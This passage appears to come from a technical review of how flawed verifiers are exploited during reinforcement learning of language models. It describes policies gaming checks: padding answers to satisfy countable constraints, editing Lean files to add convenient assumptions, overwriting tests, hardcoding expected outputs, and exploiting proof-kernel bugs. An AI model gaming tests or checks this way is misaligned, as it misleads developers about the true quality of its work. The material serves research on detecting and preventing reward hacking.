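The size of each drop depends on the mix of test cases. Ray's 500 wrong tool calls covered eight error types, apparently in equal numbers, but a real policy would concentrate on whichever type earned the most reward. A rule that closes a small gap in this table could therefore matter a lot in training. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray designed the strict checkers with these errors in mind.

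Ray tested how an optimizer would use these gaps by running two simple search methods that chose among ready-made response templates and learned only from the checker's verdicts. With the faulty arithmetic and tool-call checkers, the average reward reached 0.97 to 1.00, although only 15% to 18% of the chosen responses were correct. With the strict checkers, reward and correctness were necessarily equal, at 0.76 to 0.92, because Ray also used those checkers to measure correctness.

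The search found a wrong response that the faulty checker accepted within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. Two random picks would succeed about 94% of the time if three-quarters of the templates were exploits, so these rates mostly reflect the share of templates that were exploits. The search did not use a language model, and a model that rarely writes such responses would take longer to find them.

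Ray found far fewer errors in real checkers. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on what the task required. A stricter checker based on the algebra software SymPy accepted none of the 60 and all 40 right responses, but it could read only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls because it could not parse any of them, so this result doesn't show whether it would catch a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

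Each added rule can also make a checker reject correct answers, which was the more common error in the mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested. Ray therefore advises developers to report how many responses a checker can parse, how many it accepts, and how many wrong ones it accepts.

### Constraints that a program can count

A checker can also work perfectly and still reward bad responses. Benchmarks for instruction following often add a countable constraint to an ordinary request, such as requiring the answer to contain exactly five numbers. A program can check the constraint without error, but it cannot check whether the response answers the request.

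Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that leading models already exploit such gaps. On one request, three language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation an average rating of 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This met the requirement and received full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00. Across the models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

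Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for the response. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The constraint checker stands in for the first term on the right, which is high when the response satisfies the constraint. The reward omits the second term, which measures how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," has a very high first term and a low second term.

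One study trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 requests that included constraints. Rewarding the models only for satisfying constraints raised the average share satisfied on a separate benchmark from 27% to 45%, but the average quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points where training turned a failed constraint into a satisfied one. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model had satisfied the constraint before training, so the policy was taking shortcuts even on constraints it could already meet.

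One repair adds the missing term to the reward, using the starting model's probabilities for the response given the request alone. With this term added, the policy padded its responses with repeated phrases, as it had under the rewards for average confidence. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show this change.

| Reward used in training | Constraints satisfied | Quality (out of 10) | Average length in tokens |
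|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 37% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus bounded bonus (CALIF) | 29% | 4.01 | 550 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, CALIF, which gives a bonus only when a response's likelihood is within a set range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-probability per token of the first answer sets the lower limit, and that of the second sets the upper limit, both measured given the request alone. If the limits are −1.6 and −0.9, a response that satisfies the constraint gets a reward of 1 at −5.9, which is below the range, and 1.1 at −1.2, which is within it. At −0.7 it gets 0, because so high a likelihood suggests repetition.

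A bonus of 0.1 can matter even when an empty answer still earns 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight responses to a request satisfy the constraint and four of them earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as they would if the bonus were ten times larger. The bonus has much less influence when some of the responses fail the constraint, because the difference between 0 and 1 then accounts for most of the spread in rewards.

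Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 35% and kept quality at 4.59. This was less than half the gain from training on constraints alone, though part of that larger gain came from responses that barely answered the request. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left only 0.8 percentage points of improvement in constraint satisfaction. A language model rated quality, but CALIF did not train on those ratings, so the policy had no opportunity to learn that judge's weaknesses.

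### Proof checkers

Formal proof is the strictest form of rule-based checking available. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, a policy cannot get a wrong step past it. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) emphasises that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not certify that the statement matches the intended problem, or that the program computing the reward has used the kernel properly.

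Several proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, exposed a fault of the second kind. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Zhu traced three of the model's wrong proofs to one bug. A command that searches for a proof left a step open without reporting it, and a second error then stopped Lean from recording the theorem. Because of the bug, Lean displayed neither error, so the file seemed to contain a finished proof. The Lean developer Kim Morrison called this a bug in the user interface rather than the kernel, since Lean had never accepted the theorem. A reward program that checked whether Lean had recorded the theorem would have rejected all three proofs.

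*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a wider gap in the checker that the Chinese company Meituan used to train a 560-billion-parameter prover. The reward program confirmed that the file compiled and that the wording of the target theorem was unchanged, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem. The pass rate rose sharply around step 80 because the policy had learned to add convenient assumptions, or to redefine a term in the theorem so that the same words meant something trivial.

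The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the whole file, resumed training from step 80, and then tested 1,024 proofs from each version of the policy.

| Check | Policy that learned to cheat (step 100) | Policy retrained with the stricter check (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward program | 97.6% accepted | 68.6% accepted |
| Stricter check | 27.9% accepted | 48.7% accepted |

After the repair, the retrained policy did much worse on the original measure but wrote far more valid proofs. It still sometimes cheated. The original program would have accepted 203 of its proofs that the stricter check rejected.

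The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that let a specially written program inside a proof file prove any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second could get false proofs past even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on this second bug. He produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

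Running a second checker gives only partial protection. An independently written one, nanoda, did not share the second bug, but the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explain that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Exploiting either kernel bug requires a program that manipulates Lean from inside the proof file. Meituan's stricter check looks for such programs, so a training loop can reduce the risk by rejecting any proof that contains one.

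### Misstated theorems

A flawless kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A documented case comes from miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems in Lean. The original problem states that

(⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5

and asks for (⁴√11)^(6x + 2), which is 121/25. The Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean treated the 1 and the 4 as whole numbers, for which its division rounds down, so the power became 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, the assumption turned into 1 = 1/5.

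The formal theorem is true because anything follows from a false assumption, but it has nothing to do with fourth roots. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by deriving the contradiction. Zhu reported the case in *ProverBench*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, and suggested that the model may have learned to recognise such errors during reinforcement learning. One proof cannot settle whether it did, but a training loop would certainly have rewarded this proof.

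The same discussion turned up errors in DeepSeek's ProverBench benchmark. One problem concerns a particular linear function T for which T(1, 0) = 3. The Lean version included an axiom that this holds for every linear function on pairs of whole numbers. The function that always returns 0 is linear, so the axiom implies that 0 = 3, and a prover can use it to prove anything.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically searched for such faults in 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. They found 398 problems in which a program could prove an error, such as contradictory assumptions or a counterexample to the theorem. This total may count the same error more than once, because several versions repeat the same problems. It also leaves out errors of meaning, which a program cannot prove. For example, Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection was stated in a weaker form than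 Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the weaker version.

Misstatements can also make a theorem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and retested two provers that had solved none of them; one prover solved three and the other two. Impossible and trivial theorems partly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, but not in training. An impossible theorem has no effect on the policy because every attempt fails, while one with a contradictory assumption yields reward and trains the policy to look for contradictions.

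The best protection is a short statement that people can read. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026, and the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. AI agents wrote the intermediate statements, but an error in one could only have hindered the proof. As long as the goal relies on standard definitions, a reader needs to check only that line to know what Claude proved.

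A training loop needs thousands of statements, and developers usually have language models translate them from ordinary mathematics. Meituan's team had two other models vote on whether each translation matched the original problem, so part of the reward again depends on judges. Such judges are of limited help. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 92 problems for known types of error, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

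*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false target statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every target statement before anyone attempts a proof, and review it again if proofs keep failing. Repeated failure does not help detect contradictory assumptions, because they make a statement easy to prove.

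## How accepted errors grow during training, and what is needed to detect them

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers may barely affect training or may ruin it, depending largely on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to write a keyword that triggers systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

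### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a difference of 0.7 instead of 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general rule. For a response whose true reward r is 0 or 1,

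average reward = FPR + J · r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, leaving the true signal multiplied by J. With J = 0.7, learning slows but keeps its direction.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is then J/σ. The errors in the example reduce this gap from 2.00 to 1.41 (a 30% loss) on a question the policy gets right half the time, from 3.33 to 1.86 (44%) on one it gets right 10% of the time, and from 3.33 to 1.58 (53%) on one it gets right 90% of the time. These errors therefore weaken the signal more on very hard and very easy questions than on those in between.

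In Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy climbs towards 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and falls towards zero when J is negative. In their programming experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy also changed direction at J = 0. But real training runs are finite, so a run that improves more slowly ends with lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-3B scored at most 16.0 in those experiments with J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

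Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random verifier error training can tolerate in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of responses, which flips the sign of every advantage in the group. The average signal is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% as strong at p = 0.2. At error rates up to 20%, the average score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%, although the confidence intervals allow losses of up to about four points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

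Reversing the results of individual responses did more damage. With 10% of results reversed, the best score was 86.4%, against 90.0% with clean rewards. One likely reason is that a single reversal among eight failed responses gives one bad response a very large advantage, while reversing all eight leaves them equal. In both cases, Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to average out. They point out that redrawing the errors does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

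A developer who knows both error rates can also correct for them. Subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward. Cai and colleagues had to bypass GRPO's normalisation to use this correction, because it cancels any such rescaling. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for all responses, which is false when a policy can learn to trigger an error.

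### A rare exploit that training makes common

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, 2% are a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, and 78% are wrong answers that it rejects. The verifier accepts 2 out of every 80 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 2.5% and J is 0.975. The noise formula predicts that training should go almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

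The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. Correct answers therefore stay ten times as common as exploits, and both become more common as rejected answers become rarer.

| Policy | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 78% | 2.5% | 0.975 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 61% | 6% | 32% | 16% | 0.84 |
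| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.02% | 99.8% | 0.002 |

As the penalty weakens, exploits approach 2/22 of all outputs, or about 9%. Accuracy and the share of exploits both more than quadruple. The verifier does not change, but its false-positive rate rises from 2.5% to nearly 100% because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are ones it accepts. A false-positive rate measured before training therefore does not reliably predict the rate at the end.

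In practice, training takes many small gradient steps, which may not preserve the ratio. If each question had its own parameters, the more common of two accepted answers would become increasingly dominant, because the policy would sample it more often and training would reinforce it more often. In the example, the exploit would gradually fade. On a harder question, with correct answers at 1% and the exploit at 2%, the correct answers would fade instead.

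### Why one exploit can outrun many right answers

Language models use the same parameters for every question, which can reverse this result. Suppose the same exploit works on 100 questions like the one in the example, each with a different right answer. In plain policy-gradient training, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. On each question, the right answer gets a push of 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156 and the exploit gets 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.0156.

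Now suppose that a push on a string for one question also pushes that string on every other question, at a tenth of the strength. The right answers gain nothing because they all differ. The exploit is the same string on every question, so it gets a tenth of a push from each of the 99 others. This brings its total to 0.170, slightly more than the right answer gets.

If the verifier accepted the exploit on only 5 of the 100 questions, the exploit would earn 0 on each of the other 95, where the average reward is 0.20. Each of those questions would therefore push it down by 0.004. The total push on a question where the exploit works would then be about −0.016, so the policy would give it less often even there.

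The example exaggerates the difference, because right answers often share a method, and learning it on one question helps with others. An exploit has the advantage when it is easier to reuse than the method. For instance, a command that overwrites a test file works unchanged on every programming task.

Li and colleagues measured this carry-over in their multiplication model. When the verifier accepted one wrong string on all 64 problems, the gradients that raised its probability on different problems had an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the right answers. The model was small enough to compute the probability of all 100 possible answers at every step, so they trained on exact gradients instead of estimating them from samples. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 12.8% to 2.5% when each wrong string was accepted on one problem, and ended at 16.0% when one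 string was accepted on all of them.

The ten runs behind the 16.0% average ended anywhere between 2% and 56%. With three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing disappeared and accuracy with the universal string stayed at 95.9%. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the amplification, at least in a model of this size.

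A KL penalty pulled the results back towards the starting ratio, as the formula predicts. This was harmful when training would otherwise have removed the errors. When each string worked on only one problem, a strong penalty kept the share of errors at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

The strongest evidence that training need not amplify accepted errors comes from ordinary test suites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps per run. Five runs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and five by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same.

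The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger test sets, but the models trained on the larger sets scored only 0.20 points higher on separate tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Among the programs that the original tests accepted during training, the share that failed the larger set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps either.

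Not all of these programs were wrong, because the larger test sets also contain mistakes. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the task that leaked most, the 55 confirmed errors were all different programs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the model already made, and that the policy did not learn to exploit the tests. Two other small models showed similar results.

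This result resembles the fixed ratio in the three-class example, although Zhang trained without a KL penalty. It covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, so accepted errors could still grow in larger models or longer runs. Even so, in about 12% of the groups of responses with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so only failing programs received positive advantage.

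### A few examples of cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found much stronger amplification. They turned the number puzzle Countdown into a programming task with two files. One holds the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and the other holds the test. The policy can edit both, so it can fill in a correct expression, change the target number or make the test always pass. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

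When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

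The researchers also varied the share of cheating examples in a set kept at 2,000 examples. In three smaller models, cheating started later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%, and in two of them it also settled at a lower rate. The difference came from the share of cheating examples, not the size of the set.

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote the expected answers into its code instead of editing the test. Khalifa and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. Among the model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. A language model identified these cases, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

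### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in how widely each exploit works. Overwriting the test file succeeds on every Countdown puzzle, while an incorrect program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless on the next. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain the opposite results, but nobody has measured in either experiment how much reinforcing an exploit on one task affects the model's behavior on others.

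Even a universal exploit spreads only if the policy produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not use an exploit that was always available. The 1.2% of fine-tuning examples that contained cheating made the policy far more likely to produce the exploit that often. Removing them before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and led to higher true performance than any other remedy tested.

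Exploits also differ in how they affect the rest of the response. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it at the start and still got most sums right. When the word was "python", the model wrote a program and then made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

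To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues computed a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give responses containing the phrase. It is positive if those responses are right more often than others. When a phrase was common, a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the true part of the reward made them less likely before the exploit could spread.

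The verifier's overall error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. They then had the verifier accept errors on only one side of the right answer. It initially made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed all answers in the same direction.

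Wrongly rejecting right answers did less lasting harm. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B recovered by answering in Chinese.

### Errors in the reasons for an answer

A verifier may judge an answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of explaining why an access rule allows or blocks a request, given ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can compute exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward measures how well the features the model cites match these.

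The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either the exact reward or a flawed version of it. Before training, they estimated each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
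| Reasons that are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The exact reasons, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact reasons, confusing some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

*Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.*

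A set of cited features is sufficient to determine the decision if changing the other features could not alter that decision. Citing every feature always meets this condition, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three mattered. On separate requests, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 in the run where the true reward fell to 0.667.

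The verifier that checked only the decision caused a different problem. Almost every response had the right decision, so all the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps.

Random misreading did about as much damage as padding. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations, so this rate is not comparable to the 15% noise that training has been found to tolerate. A developer would also have seen different warning signs, because the reported reward was lower than the true reward with misreading but nearly perfect with padding.

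Verifiers that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it, after the researchers adjusted for selection error and for steps with no signal. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, rewarding sufficient reasons again lowered the true reward in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the damage was much smaller (0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22), and they could not explain why. Selection error is therefore better for flagging a risky verifier than for predicting how much harm it will do.

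### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the point at which rising reward starts to hide falling correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let p be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then

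c = p(1 − q)

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q stays at 0.2, correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.48. If q rises to 0.4 at the same time, correctness falls to 0.36, even though the reward has gone up by the same amount. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

Whether q grows depends on the gradients. Write g for the direction that makes correct responses more likely, h for the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, and n for the direction that makes rejected responses more likely, each measured as the gradient of the log-probability of that whole group. Moya and colleagues proved that q grows exactly when

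(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones helps errors more than it helps correct responses. It can also be negative, which holds the errors back. The second term is never negative and, for given gradients, increases with q, so errors that are already common can contribute to their own growth.

In a small simulation, how correctness changed depended on the starting value of q. Correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong. Reward rose in all three cases.

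### Why more logging cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues proved that no method can reliably detect the change from the training record alone, for instance by looking for a jump in reward or a drop in the variety of responses. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, gradient and parameter.

Suppose two training runs have the same starting model, verifier and random numbers. Every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Both runs draw the same first prompt, sample the same response, receive the same reward and make the same update, so their models are identical at the start of the second step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Since the two training records are also identical, any monitor that uses only the record gives the same result for both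 runs, and that result is wrong for one of them.

Even when we know that some accepted responses are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the verifier's rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. Training should make B less common if only A is right, and A less common if only B is right. The record of responses and rewards is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on that record can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct responses. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it uses only the policy and the verifier's rewards.

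Monitoring can still help, but it needs information about correctness that the verifier's verdicts do not contain. Knowledge of the task can supply this by ruling out one of the two cases. In Countdown-Code, a program that compares the files before and after can detect cheating without solving any puzzles, because the designers know that solving a puzzle honestly never requires changing the target or the test. A sudden change in response length is also a good reason to inspect the responses, but someone then has to check whether they are correct.

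### Correcting training with audited responses

Moya and colleagues add this information by auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether each is correct. Training against the errors they find can suppress correct responses too, because correct responses and errors share parameters.

Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Let G be the gradient of the verifier's reward and H the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. The update becomes

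G − λ · (H − the part of H that lies along G)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is at right angles to G, so to a first approximation it leaves the rate at which acceptance grows unchanged. Any reduction in errors must then show up as an equal gain in correct responses.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with G = (2, 0) and H = (0.5, 1). Following G alone increases accepted errors at a rate of 1 and correct responses at a rate of 3, for a total of 4. The part of H perpendicular to G is (0, 1), so with λ = 2 the update is (2, −2). Accepted errors now fall at a rate of 1 and correct responses rise at a rate of 5, so the total is still 4.

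The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The verifier accepts every correct response, and neither the verifier nor the set of prompts changes during training.
- Training follows exact gradients in continuous time, without sampling noise or large steps.
- Both correct responses and accepted errors keep a positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly.
- The audit covers every accepted error that the policy can produce, and its labels are right.
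- The correction outweighs the pressure towards errors. To bound the share of errors over a whole run, it also has to remain strong enough throughout.

If the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Full coverage is sufficient, but auditing only some responses also works if the errors found would push the update in roughly the same direction as the errors missed. Auditors can select responses at random and weight each error by one divided by its chance of selection, which gives the right update direction on average. With few audits the weights are large, so a single update may still go the wrong way.

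Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

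The experiment favored the method in some ways. It had one planted exploit, which was common from the start, and a program could label every audited response without error. On most tasks, people would have to supply the labels, and the number of labels needed depends on how rare the errors are.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler use of outside information, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the exploit had only caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. With the "python" exploit, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so nearly all the useful signal came from the steps with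 the perfect one.

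## Loops in which the model writes its own tasks

Most of the loops described so far use questions from people, even if they don't need human answers. Developers can also automate the questions by training one copy of a model, the Challenger, to write tasks and another, the Solver, to answer them. A good Challenger would keep the tasks just beyond what the Solver can do. But the Challenger also trains on a proxy reward, so the loop contains two policies that can raise their scores without getting better.

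### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built such a loop for mathematics, starting from a single base model and no questions at all. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver, whose parameters stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times.
2. A program finds the most frequent answer to each question and the share p of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when p is one half.
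3. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The loop keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
4. The Solver trains for 15 steps on these questions with the voting reward.

The Challenger's reward for a correctly formatted question is

max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − s)

where s is the share of the batch taken up by this question and others like it. A program measures likeness by the word sequences that two questions have in common. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies, each of them loses 0.25. The Challenger's instructions also ask it for the answer to its own question, but the loop ignores that answer.

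### Why vague questions earn as much as hard ones

The target of one half comes from a lower limit on how far a policy still is from the best one. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, this limit is set by the variance of its reward, p(1 − p), and is highest at p = ½. In R-Zero, however, p is the rate of agreement with the majority answer, which equals the probability of a correct answer only when the majority is right.

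The question "A family has two children, and one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys?" has two readings. The answer is 1/3 if the question means that at least one child is a boy, and 1/2 if it refers to a particular child. A Solver that switches between the two readings might give each answer five times.

| Question | Solver's ten answers | p | Reward before the repetition penalty | Used to train the Solver |
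|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | Nine right, one wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Clear and hard | Five right, five different errors | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Two possible readings | Five of each answer | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Hopelessly garbled | No more than two alike | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |

The reward depends on the Solver's answers only through p, so a vague question can earn as much as a difficult one. Vague questions are also easier to write, since leaving out a condition takes no mathematical skill. Huang and colleagues point out that the filter in step 3 removes many ill-posed questions, and without it the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter catches only questions whose answers vary widely, so a question with two readings gets through. Training then makes the Solver settle on one reading, after which that question earns the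 Challenger little and the Challenger has to find another ambiguous one. The Challenger could therefore keep earning reward for many rounds while the Solver learns only which reading to pick.

One alternative is to reward the Challenger for questions that the Solver answers better with a specific kind of help. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images using software tools. The Challenger's reward is the Solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. A question that the Solver gets right 90% of the time with tools and 30% without earns 0.6, while an ambiguous one that it gets right half the time either way earns nothing. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 36.6% to 43.7%, compared with 42.2% under R-Zero's reward. However, the reward measures accuracy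 as agreement with the Challenger's own answer, so the Challenger can also earn reward from a wrong answer if tools lead the Solver to the same mistake.

### Better scores, worse labels

R-Zero improved all four models in the main experiment. The table gives their average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training questions. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with further training.

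| Model | Before training | Solver trained on an untrained Challenger's questions | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in the smaller Qwen model, but only about a third in the larger one. The 4-billion-parameter model lost about 2.5 points in the fourth round, though it stayed above its starting level, and smaller models peaked sooner.

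The Solver's labels got worse from the start. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 of the Challenger's questions from each of the first three rounds. The Solver's majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 79% of them in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave 71%, 56% and 49% for the same rounds, and 42% for the fourth. Both checks show a clear decline, but its exact size is uncertain because GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes and ambiguous questions have no single right answer.

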